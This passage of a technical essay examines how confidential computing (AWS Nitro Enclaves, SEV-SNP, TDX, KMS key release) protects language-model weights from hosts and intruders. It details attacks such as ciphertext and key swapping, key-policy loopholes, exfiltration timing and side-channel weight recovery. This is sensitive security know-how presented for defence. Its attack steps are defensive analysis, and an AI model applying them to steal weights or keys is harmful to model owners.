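1. An administrator of the parent sets aside whole processor cores and at least 64 MiB of memory. Both must come from one NUMA node, a group of cores with its own attached memory. The parent keeps core 0.
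2. The parent releases these resources and copies the enclave image into the reserved memory. The image contains a kernel, its command line and the file systems for the application.
3. The parent asks the hypervisor to start the enclave, and can no longer access its cores or memory.
4. The enclave boots and sends the parent a one-byte signal to show that it is running.

A parent can have up to four enclaves, and they all end when it stops. The hypervisor clears an enclave's memory before returning it.

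An enclave has no network card, disk or login. Its only connection to the outside is a vsock, a local socket to the parent. A program on the parent has to fetch any file or web page the enclave needs. The parent can therefore delay, drop or alter anything the enclave sends or receives, and the enclave needs cryptography to detect changes. Trail of Bits notes that AWS provides no ready-made way to store data that only the enclave can reopen, so the application has to encrypt its own files and guard against rollback.

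The parent chooses the bytes that reach the enclave, but it should not be able to forge the virtio rings that carry them, because the hypervisor implements the vsock device. The enclave's driver is therefore in a safer position than a virtio driver in a confidential VM. The application still has to parse whatever the parent sends, and a memory error in the parsing code can expose the weights. Trail of Bits advises treating an enclave as a single trust zone, so if one program is compromised, all of them should be considered compromised.

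### What the PCRs record

The hypervisor stores its measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). The descriptions of PCR3 and PCR4 in this table come from Automata Network's *AWS Nitro Enclaves*.

| Register | What it records |
|---|---|
| PCR0 | Kernel, command line and all file systems in the image |
| PCR1 | Kernel, command line and the first file system, used for booting |
| PCR2 | The remaining file systems, which contain the application |
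| PCR3 | The access role that AWS has assigned to the parent |
| PCR4 | The parent's instance ID |
| PCR8 | The certificate that signed the image |

PCR0 does the job of the launch measurement:

`PCR0 = SHA-384(48 zero bytes, SHA-384(kernel, command line, file systems))`

An enclave's PCR0 hash includes the kernel, whereas an SEV-SNP or TDX customer has to check whether theirs does. But the formula for PCR0 joins the parts of the image without marking the boundaries between them, so moving the first few bytes of the application's file system to the end of the boot file system leaves PCR0 unchanged. Trail of Bits knew of no way to exploit this, but recommends also checking PCR1 and PCR2, which would change.

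The owner also needs trustworthy expected PCR values. AWS's tool for building images normally runs on an EC2 instance and adds some precompiled programs from Amazon. Trail of Bits compared copies of the program that starts the enclave and the driver that communicates with the hypervisor from three sources, and each source gave different hashes. Builds can differ for harmless reasons, so this doesn't show tampering, but it means the owner can't easily check those two files against their source code. If an intruder controls the machine that builds the image, PCR0 will be a measurement of the intruder's version. The owner should build the image on another machine and take the expected PCRs from that build.

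None of these registers identifies the hypervisor. PCR3 and PCR4 tie the enclave to a particular parent instance but do not measure the software on it.

### Clock, randomness and the shared cache

An enclave should use kvm-clock. Intel's developers disabled this clock in their TDX kernel because it relies on the host, but on Nitro the trusted hypervisor supplies the clock data and the parent has no control over it. When Trail of Bits forced an enclave to start without kvm-clock, the enclave's date was 30 November 1999. Trail of Bits recommends that the application confirm at run time that the kernel is using kvm-clock.

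The hypervisor also supplies randomness through a device called nsm-hwrng. Because this hypervisor is trusted, an enclave can treat the device's output as secret, which a confidential VM cannot do with a random-number device from its host. The application can check that the kernel has selected the device, and it can fetch more random bytes from AWS over an encrypted connection. The extra bytes help if one source is faulty, but they add little protection against AWS, which supplies both.

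The parent may still be able to observe the enclave through the processor's cache. *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* says, in the chapter *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, that an enclave shares no cores or memory with its parent. This keeps the first two levels of cache separate on most processors, but the third level usually serves all the cores in a NUMA node. Since the enclave's cores come from the parent's allocation, the parent may keep other cores in the same node and share that cache with the enclave. AWS says that some instance sizes share parts of this cache "non-simultaneously", but does not explain how this applies to an enclave and its parent.

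Trail of Bits considers the danger debatable and points to research showing that attacks through this cache are feasible in public clouds. For an enclave that serves a language model, the tokenizer's look-ups would be an obvious target. The owner can avoid sharing the cache by renting a parent that spans two NUMA nodes and giving the enclave a whole node, which is expensive. A hostile administrator could undo this, because the parent chooses the cores. Outsiders could rely on the arrangement only if the enclave added evidence of it to its attestation document.

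### A key request to AWS KMS

The owner can run a key server, as with a confidential VM, or leave the checking to AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). A KMS key never leaves the service. To protect a large file such as the weights, the owner has KMS generate a separate data key and return two copies of it, one unencrypted and one encrypted under the KMS key. The owner encrypts the weights with the unencrypted copy, deletes that copy, and stores the encrypted one next to the weights.

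When the enclave starts, it gets the data key back as follows:

1. The parent sends the enclave the encrypted weights, the encrypted data key and a set of AWS credentials. KMS requires credentials even from an enclave.
2. The enclave generates a key pair. It asks the hypervisor for an attestation document that contains the public key, the PCRs and the time.
3. The enclave opens a TLS connection to KMS, which the parent relays. It sends a Decrypt request with the encrypted data key and the attestation document.
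4. KMS verifies the credentials, the document's signature and its age, which may not exceed five minutes. It compares the PCRs with the key policy, the list of rules about who may use the key.
5. KMS decrypts the data key and encrypts it again under the enclave's public key.
6. The enclave recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

Even if the parent has the whole reply, it can't decrypt it without the enclave's private key. Only a few KMS operations accept an attestation document. Encrypt is not one of them, so an enclave that needs to protect its own output should request a data key and encrypt the output with it.

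### The attestation document and the rest of the request

The third post in Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, from August 2026, examines what can go wrong in this exchange. The attestation document proves which enclave holds the private key. The hypervisor signs the PCRs and the public key in it, but not the operation requested from KMS, the encrypted data key or the identifier of the KMS key. A hash of the request could go in the document's nonce field or its field for the enclave's own data, but KMS ignores both.

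If the parent has suitable credentials and obtains a document that is one minute old, it can attach the document to its own requests for the next four minutes. It could send KMS requests to decrypt five data keys, keep the replies and give them to the enclave later in any order. Only the enclave can read the replies, but a program that receives the wrong key may mix up two customers' files or repeat a completed step.

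A parent that can alter the connection has a simpler attack that doesn't involve KMS. The enclave's public key is in the attestation document, so the parent can choose a data key, encrypt it under that public key and return it as if it came from KMS. This doesn't help the parent decrypt the existing weights. But if the enclave had asked for a new data key to encrypt fine-tuned weights, it would use the key the parent chose, and the parent could read the result.

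Trail of Bits considers these attacks basically unsolvable without a secure channel. TLS therefore has to end inside the enclave. If a program on the parent handles TLS and forwards the contents over the vsock, the parent can read and change every request. AWS's proxy only relays the enclave's traffic, and AWS's *Nitro Enclaves concepts* describes the session as protected from the parent. That protection requires the enclave to verify that it is talking to KMS. The owner should put Amazon's certificate authority in the measured image and have the enclave reject all others.

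Trail of Bits found that flaws in AWS's own C library for enclaves would let a parent exploit the enclave, and it recommends other libraries. Even with correct TLS, the parent can see when the enclave contacts KMS and how much data they exchange.

### Swapped ciphertexts and keys

TLS protects a request only after the enclave has composed it. The parent supplies the encrypted data keys and files and can swap them before the enclave sends anything.

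Suppose the enclave stores a settings file for each of two customers. Each file is encrypted with its own data key, and one KMS key encrypts both data keys. When the enclave asks for customer A's file, the parent supplies customer B's file and encrypted data key instead. KMS decrypts the data key, the file passes its integrity check, and the enclave applies B's settings to A.

An encryption context in KMS can prevent the parent from swapping one customer's encrypted data key for another's. The context is a label that the caller attaches when KMS encrypts the key and must repeat to decrypt it. If the enclave asks KMS to decrypt a key with the label "customer A" but the parent has supplied customer B's key, decryption fails. The enclave has to choose the label itself, because if it reads the label from a file the parent supplies, the parent can swap that too.

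The attack is worse if the parent has permission to create data keys under the same KMS key. The parent can then write its own settings and encrypt them with the right label, and the enclave will accept them. Settings that turn on a diagnostic dump could expose the weights. The owner may need permission to create data keys when preparing the first files, but should then remove it from every role outside the enclave.

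The parent can also swap the KMS key. A Decrypt request doesn't have to name the KMS key, because the encrypted data key contains a reference to it, so the parent can supply a data key encrypted under a KMS key of its own. If the enclave uses that data key to encrypt logs or fine-tuned weights, the parent can decrypt them. To prevent this, the owner should write the KMS key's full identifier into the measured image, and the enclave should send that identifier with every request and check that the reply contains the same one. An alias is not enough, because the parent supplies the credentials that determine which account and region the alias refers to.

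### How a key policy can undo a correct measurement

Even a perfect enclave doesn't protect the weights if the key policy lets someone else decrypt the data key. Trail of Bits gives an example policy with two rules. The first lets the account's root user do anything with the key. The second lets a certain role decrypt, but only with an attestation document that has the right PCR0. The policy appears to let only the root user and the enclave use the key.

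In KMS, however, the first rule also lets the account's administrators grant access through ordinary permissions. Any role with such a grant can use KMS to decrypt the data key without an enclave or an attestation document. If the parent has such a role, an intruder there can obtain the data key with one request and decrypt the weights, while the enclave's measurement stays correct. The owner can prevent this by naming a specific administrator in the first rule and denying that administrator the right to decrypt.

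A rule based on PCR0 admits one exact build, so the owner has to change the policy with every update. It is more convenient to use PCR8, which admits any image signed with the owner's certificate. However, whoever has the signing key can then produce an enclave that KMS will accept, and an old image with a known flaw still qualifies. Trail of Bits criticised AWS's original instructions because they had developers copy the signing key to an EC2 instance, where an intruder might find it. Developers can now keep the signing key in KMS.

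PCR3 is a useful additional condition because, without it, an attacker with stolen credentials could choose another EC2 instance that makes a cache attack easier and run the owner's genuine image there.

A user who sends prompts to the service has a harder problem, because the operator can change the key's policy after the user has checked the enclave. Trail of Bits describes a partial remedy in which the operator adds a rule that prohibits anyone from changing the policy, and the enclave checks the policy against a hash in its image before using the key. But the key's owner can ask AWS Support to restore the default policy, and Trail of Bits knows of no public log that would reveal such a change.

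### AWS's case for a small trusted hypervisor

AWS argues that its hypervisor deserves trust because it is small and nobody can log in to it. Wilson (2026), an AWS engineer, explains in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that separate cards handle networking and storage, that the hypervisor has no shell or other interactive access, and that no person or system has a way to read an EC2 instance's memory. AWS has written the restrictions on its operators into its service terms.

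If these claims are true, they answer the objections to a host's size and its administrators' access. But AWS can update the Nitro System while customers' machines are running, so customers have to trust the people and processes that determine what goes into an update.

NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims. The review covered Nitro's administrative interfaces and the processes for building and managing them, so it is useful evidence about operator access. A sound design can still contain programming errors, and AWS has tried to rule some of these out with mathematical proof.

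### The Nitro Isolation Engine

The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small program that runs beneath the rest of the Nitro Hypervisor on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's own Arm processor. AWS announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in 2026. The engine controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach (Mulligan 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). The rest of the hypervisor still controls which virtual machines run and where, but it must use the engine for any operation that touches their memory or registers. A bug in the rest of the hypervisor should therefore not be enough to expose a customer's data.

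Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists what AWS has proved about the engine:

- The verified operations do what their specification requires.
- The code has no memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer.
- The code never stops with a run-time error.
- No unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.

The proof of confidentiality compares two imaginary servers that differ only in one guest's secret, say a 0 on the first and a 1 on the second. If both carry out the same operation and another guest then sees a difference, that other guest could learn the secret. AWS proved that this can't happen through the verified operations, except where the design deliberately permits a guest to release information. The models and proofs total about 330,000 lines, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checks every step.

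A proof of this kind applies to a mathematical model of the system. Saidi states that the proof assumes the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Amazon's *Isabelle/HOL* adds that the proof relies on a formal description of the Graviton5 architecture. A processor fault like the one behind StackWarp would break these assumptions without making any step of the proof wrong. AWS's lists of proved properties don't include resistance to cache and timing attacks.

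Chong, Dockins and colleagues say that the proof covers the engine's main operations for managing virtual machines, guest power management and some of the handling of memory faults. It doesn't yet cover device management or the virtual interrupt controller. These omissions are substantial, given how often researchers have attacked confidential VMs through devices and interrupts, though the parent of an enclave controls neither.

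AWS's announcements of the engine do not mention enclaves. An enclave on a Graviton5 parent probably still benefits from it, because an enclave is a virtual machine and the engine controls access to all virtual machines' memory on those servers. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* says that enclaves use the same hypervisor technology as EC2 instances, and in May 2026 its list of unsupported Graviton types included none with Graviton5. But the operations AWS lists as verified do not include the steps specific to enclaves, such as taking memory from a running parent, measuring the image and signing the attestation document, so an owner should not treat the enclave boundary as formally proved. Enclaves on Intel, AMD and older Graviton servers don't have the engine.

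### The objection that the customer still trusts AWS

AWS writes the hypervisor, owns the servers, holds the attestation keys and runs KMS. Trail of Bits concludes that a customer "must completely trust AWS", and contrasts this with Intel's SGX, where one company signs the attestation and another runs the cloud. SEV-SNP and TDX differ from Nitro in the same way. To forge a TDX quote, a cloud provider would have to find a flaw in Intel's technology, but AWS could sign a false attestation document with its own key.

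The proofs don't remove this dependence. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs, which would let them check the claims about that code. A customer would still need evidence that a particular server runs that code, and the PCRs contain none. Attesting the hypervisor would help only if someone other than AWS signed the attestation.

Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2023), most of them at Microsoft Research, see substantial risks in relying on a provider's hypervisor. They also point out that an untrusted hypervisor can still attack confidential VMs through side channels. Customers therefore have to either trust the hypervisor or defend against it.

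Whether an enclave or a confidential VM is better depends on whom the model owner fears. Enclaves are a good defence against the owner's own administrators and intruders in the parent instance. SEV-SNP and TDX don't provide this protection by themselves, because an administrator who can log in to the guest is inside the protected area. But an enclave offers almost no more protection than an ordinary EC2 instance against a dishonest or compromised AWS. An owner worried about AWS needs a key server outside AWS and a confidential VM, despite the record of attacks on SEV-SNP and TDX.

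### Room for a large model

Many language models are too big or too slow to run in an enclave. All the enclave's memory must come from one NUMA node of the parent, so even a very large instance can't give it all of its memory. Files take up the same memory, because the enclave has no disk. Trail of Bits found that the file system can occupy about 40–50% of the enclave's memory. To save a 100-gigabyte weights file there, the enclave would need 200 to 250 gigabytes of memory. The owner can reduce this by having the inference program decrypt the weights as they arrive over the vsock, without saving the file first.

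The lack of a GPU is a bigger obstacle. QEMU's *AWS Nitro Enclaves* lists an enclave's resources as memory, virtual processors and the vsock, which is its only means of communication. Any GPU stays with the parent, so the enclave would have to give the parent the decrypted weights to use it. AWS doesn't support enclaves on its `p6-b200` instances, which have Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

An enclave can run a small model on its processor cores, or a larger one slowly, but it is better suited to protecting keys and small amounts of sensitive data. For example, AWS offers an enclave that holds a web server's private key while the server runs on the parent instance.

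For AI workloads, Wilson points to Attestable AMIs, machine images that let a whole EC2 instance prove what software it booted, using a virtual TPM. The model can then use the instance's GPU, and AWS says its operators can't access data sent there. The instance no longer has an untrusted parent, so the owner has to build the image without logins or other ways for administrators to reach the weights. The guarantee still depends on AWS, which supplies both the hypervisor and the TPM.

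## What a clean measurement guarantees for model weights

An owner who chooses a confidential VM over a Nitro Enclave may reason that the measurement is clean, so the host cannot obtain the weights. That conclusion needs six premises:

1. The measured image is the one that the owner reviewed.
2. A genuine and patched platform signed the attestation report.
3. Nobody compromised the guest after launch.
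4. The weights key went only to this guest, while it was running.
5. The decrypted weights never leave protected memory.
6. The guest's memory accesses, traffic and answers do not reveal the weights.

If all six are true, the host can't get the weights from this guest, though it may still find them elsewhere. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, notes that insecure backups may expose the weights.

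### Which premises the measurement supports

| Premise | What a clean measurement shows | What else the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed image | The guest's initial contents match the expected hash | A trustworthy build, a careful review and a record of software loaded later |
| Genuine, patched platform | The signing key leads back to the manufacturer | Minimum versions, safe settings and no unknown flaws |
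| Guest not compromised | Nothing | Guest software without exploitable bugs or logins |
| Key only to this live guest | Only that the guest started from the right image | A hash of the guest's public key and a fresh random number in the report, and a secure key server |
| Weights stay in protected memory | Which code handles the weights at first | Correct code and an attested GPU |
| Nothing else reveals the weights | Which code runs at first | Code whose observable behaviour does not depend on the weights, and limits on queries |

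A hash can confirm that the guest started with the expected bytes, but not that anyone reviewed those bytes well. Before 2025, for example, a reviewer could have approved a kernel whose virtio network driver lacked a check on packet lengths, and the guest would still have produced a clean measurement.

A valid signature is weaker evidence about the platform than it appears. Fabricked (Schlüter et al.) and BREAKFAST (Giersfeld et al.) both forged SEV-SNP reports, and Microsoft's reviewers found a way to forge TDX reports. If a report is forged, the premise about the key also fails.

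The launch measurement gives no information about what happens after launch. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. Heckler let a host log in to a running guest with a wrong password, and WeSee gave the host a root shell. On TDX, CVE-2025-30513 let a host read the memory of a guest that a key server might already have approved.

To run a model on a GPU, the guest has to send the weights out of its private memory in encrypted form. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured encrypted transfers of about 517 kilobytes each. At that size, a 140-gigabyte model would cross shared memory in about 271,000 pieces. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's design, found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of the accompanying metadata readable.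 The time a large transfer takes also depends on its size. The host may therefore learn the sizes of some parts of the model, but not the values of the weights.

Six premises leave more room for doubt than an owner may expect. If the owner were 95% sure of each one and they could only fail independently, the probability that all six hold would be

`0.95^6 ≈ 74%`

One platform flaw can make several premises false at once, so the true figure could be higher, but it can't exceed the owner's confidence in the least certain premise.

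### Stealing a 140-gigabyte model

Suppose the owner's model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes. Its weights take up

`70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB`

An intruder who has taken over the guest and sends them out at 1 Gbit/s needs

`140 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 Gbit/s = 1,120 seconds`

or about 19 minutes. If the intruder first rounds each parameter to four bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate, 35 gigabytes remain and take less than five minutes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. A model with two trillion would take about nine hours at two bytes each.

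The owner might limit outbound traffic to gain time. At 1 Mbit/s, sending the 140 gigabytes would take 13 days, which gives someone a chance to notice. Such a limit can work against an intruder from the internet, but a host that controls the network can ignore limits it enforces itself. Once the host controls the guest's kernel, it can also switch off any limit that the guest's own software enforces. It can even make the kernel copy the weights into shared memory, where the host can read them without using the network.

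An attacker often needs to leak much less than 140 gigabytes, because the host already stores the encrypted weights and the storage key is only 32 bytes long. Through a channel that leaks one bit per second, extracting the key would take just over four minutes, while extracting the weights would take about 35,000 years.

The guest can reduce this risk by erasing the storage key as soon as it has loaded the weights. With dm-crypt, that means closing the encrypted disk, because the kernel keeps the key while the disk is open. An intruder with full control of an SEV-SNP guest could still request a new attestation report with the same launch measurement and use it to ask for the key again. The key server should therefore refuse a second request unless the owner expects a restart.

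Fine-tuned models can be easier to steal. If the owner has fine-tuned a public model with a LoRA adapter, an attacker needs to steal only the adapter, as *Kraken* (2026) points out. An adapter one-hundredth the size of the 70-billion-parameter model would be 1.4 gigabytes and take 11 seconds to send.

Encryption doesn't hide the size of the weights file. A host that sees a 140-gigabyte file can infer that the model has about 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 140 billion at one byte. The owner can make this estimate less accurate by adding random data to the file before encrypting it.

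### Recovering weights through side channels

A host that can't get the key or take over the guest may try to work out the weights by watching the guest run. This is harder than recovering a prompt, because a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, usually done in the same order whatever the weights are. A trace of its memory accesses therefore reveals little about the weights, though researchers have looked for exceptions.

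An SEV host can see when a guest overwrites a value with an identical one, because the ciphertext repeats. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the pattern of these repeats, which depends on the neural network's intermediate results and so indirectly on its weights.

1. The attacker trains small networks on many tasks of its own and records the pattern that each one produces.
2. It trains a further network to turn such a pattern into weights for a simple substitute model.
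3. It records the pattern from a single run of the victim and generates a substitute that performs the victim's task.

The substitute has different weights from the victim but gives similar answers. In most tests, the substitutes classified 77% to 97% of inputs correctly, while the victims scored 90% to 98%. Many of these tests had only two classes, so guessing would score 50%.

The method would be hard to extend to a language model. Yuan and colleagues generate at least one substitute per class to copy a ten-class classifier. Llama 3.2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, so a direct extension would need at least 128,256 substitutes. They also simulated the traces for most of their victims, because the tracing tool they wanted did not work with current SEV-SNP firmware. AMD's ciphertext hiding, where enabled, should remove the signal.

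*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* shows how to recover actual weights. An activation function is a formula that a network applies to each neuron's total, and many implementations run different code for small and large totals. A host that stops an SGX enclave after every instruction can see which code runs. Suppose an attacker varies one input *x* and keeps the others at zero. If the code changes when the total reaches a known threshold *t*, the attacker learns that

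`weight × x + bias = t`

A second threshold gives a second equation, and the two together determine the weight and the bias. After calibration, this took about 20 runs per weight for an average error below 1%. Even if the method worked on every layer of a 70-billion-parameter model, it would need about 1.4 trillion runs. The attacker must also be able to choose the numerical inputs, but a language model converts each token of a prompt into one of a fixed set of vectors.

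Other work recovers only a model's architecture, such as the number and types of its layers. Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) did this in *DNN Latency Sequencing* by timing every instruction in an SGX enclave. A developer with a secret design has reason to protect the architecture, but an owner who has fine-tuned a public model loses little from this attack because the architecture is already public.

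Someone with physical access could measure the processor's power consumption instead. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated such an attack with noise-free measurements. Recovering an AES key took fewer than ten measurements. Extracting a working copy of an 8-layer image classifier took 5,000, and an 11-layer one took 20,000. The number of measurements grew exponentially with depth, partly because the data varies less in deeper layers and partly because rounding makes different weights produce the same result. With realistic noise, recovering even the first layer took more than ten million measurements.

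| Work | Setting | Largest or main target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | AMD SEV, partly simulated | Attention layers of a vision transformer | Substitutes with 77–97% accuracy in most tests |
| *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* | Intel SGX | Regression network with 11 inputs | All first-layer weights, some deeper ones |
| Park and colleagues | Intel SGX | Randomly generated networks | Architecture with 93.6–97.3% accuracy, depending on the library |
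| Qaiss and colleagues | Simulated power measurements | Image classifier with 21 layers | No working copy after 200,000 measurements |

None of these attacks reaches a large language model. TDXRay and SparSEEty targeted language models in confidential VMs, but they recovered users' text, and SparSEEty already needed the base model's weights. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a weakness in systems that protect only part of a language model and reuse precomputed secrets to save time. A guest with an attested GPU can keep the whole model in protected memory, so it doesn't need this shortcut.

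The lack of a demonstrated attack is only moderately reassuring. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, researchers have not systematically studied side channels specific to transformers in protected environments. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, is funding a project on leaks from confidential GPUs that serve language models. For now, stealing the storage key or taking over the guest looks far more practical than reconstructing billions of weights from side-channel traces.

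Anyone who can send prompts, including the host's operator, can also train an imitation of the model on its answers. Yuan and colleagues note that this becomes much more expensive if the service returns only answers, without their probabilities. Encrypted memory doesn't hinder this attack, so the owner has to limit what the service returns and how many queries it accepts.

### What developers and security institutes claim

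Vendors' marketing tends to be bolder than their technical documents. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for model weights during inference. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* makes the narrower claim that people with privileged access to the host, storage or network shouldn't be able to see the weights "through normal platform control". It excludes vulnerable inference code, a compromised key-release administrator, side channels and physical attacks. The owner therefore has to establish much of the six-premise argument without NVIDIA's help.

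Cohere sells access to language models, and its *Confidential Computing Primer* says that the hypervisor and cloud operator cannot read the memory of its confidential VMs. This claim is too strong for SEV-SNP, where Fabricked and BREAKFAST let hosts read that memory until AMD fixed the flaws. Cohere's *Security Model* states the goal of keeping prompts and responses from the infrastructure provider, the model provider and Cohere itself.

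Anthropic treats confidential inference as protection for its own weights as well as users' data. Its paper with Pattern Labs discusses the five security levels in a 2024 report by RAND, a research institute. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models so dangerous that the most capable states might try to steal them. At these levels RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, and requires three assurances:

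- The protected environment resists physical attacks.
- A key generated and stored inside that environment encrypts the weights.
- The code inside is specified in advance, audited and signed, and the audit confirms that it doesn't leak the weights.

A clean measurement helps only by confirming that the audited code is what started. SEV-SNP and TDX exclude important physical attacks from their threat models. In the model owner's setup, an outside server holds the storage key, so the owner would also have to change how it generates and stores keys. RAND's recommendation and the white paper are not independent, since Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, says its chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

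Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted a standard for the highest level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Its *Security Architecture* part finds that commercial AI chips still fall short. For example, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the CPU's protected environment for memory isolation and for checking code, so a break in the CPU's protection can undermine the GPU's. Current chips also can't prevent an attacker from combining individually authorised operations to extract data.

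Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that would depend less on the CPU. Only the GPU could obtain the key, and the CPU would pass on encrypted weights that it couldn't read. A host that took over the guest would then not find the decrypted weights in the guest's memory. OpenAI had proposed something similar, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. With the GPUs that the model owner can rent today, the guest decrypts the weights before passing them to the GPU.

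Commentators disagree about how much this helps against a cloud provider. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that stealing the weights would require breaking the same protections that secure users' queries. TDXRay is a counterexample because it recovers prompts without coming close to recovering the weights, and someone who steals the storage key gets the weights without seeing any prompts. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* claims that a competent team at Amazon, Microsoft or Google with unlimited physical access could extract weights from an inference machine without much difficulty. Attacks on the memory bus make this plausible, but they do not show that such a team could do it unnoticed in a working data centre.

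Confidential computing is therefore useful against curious administrators, stolen disks and many intruders on the host. It is not yet enough by itself against a provider or state prepared to attack the hardware.

### What a key-release policy can check

A key-release policy sets the conditions under which the key server releases the weights key. NVIDIA recommends that the model's provider define the policy and a separate authority enforce it. It also recommends that neither the host's operator nor the supplier of the confidential-computing software normally have the keys. If the cloud provider runs the key server, its administrators might be able to release the key without any guest.

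A strict policy for the model owner would require that:

- The certificates lead back to AMD or Intel, and, where the report identifies the chip, it is on a list of machines that the provider has confirmed are in its data centres.
- The platform's versions and mitigation bits are as recent as the owner can demand.
- The launch measurement matches a value from the owner's own current build, as do any run-time registers or virtual TPM records for software that loads later.
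- Debugging and migration are off, and the guest has the available protections against injected interrupts.
- The GPU's own report shows the expected firmware and confidential mode.
- The report contains the key server's fresh random number and a hash of the guest's public key.
- The number of releases matches the number of guests that the owner has started.

The owner can also require two people to approve any change to the policy, so that one compromised administrator can't add an image that leaks the weights.

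The policy can't detect an unreported flaw (such as StackWarp before 2025), a device on the memory bus, a host that traces the guest's memory, or an intruder who breaks in an hour after the guest receives the key. The guest could regularly send signed messages to report that all is well, but an intruder who controls the guest can send them too.

The key server can refuse later requests, but it can't take back a key it has already released. If the storage key leaks, encrypting the same weights under a new key doesn't help, because the host may have kept the old file, which the old key still decrypts.
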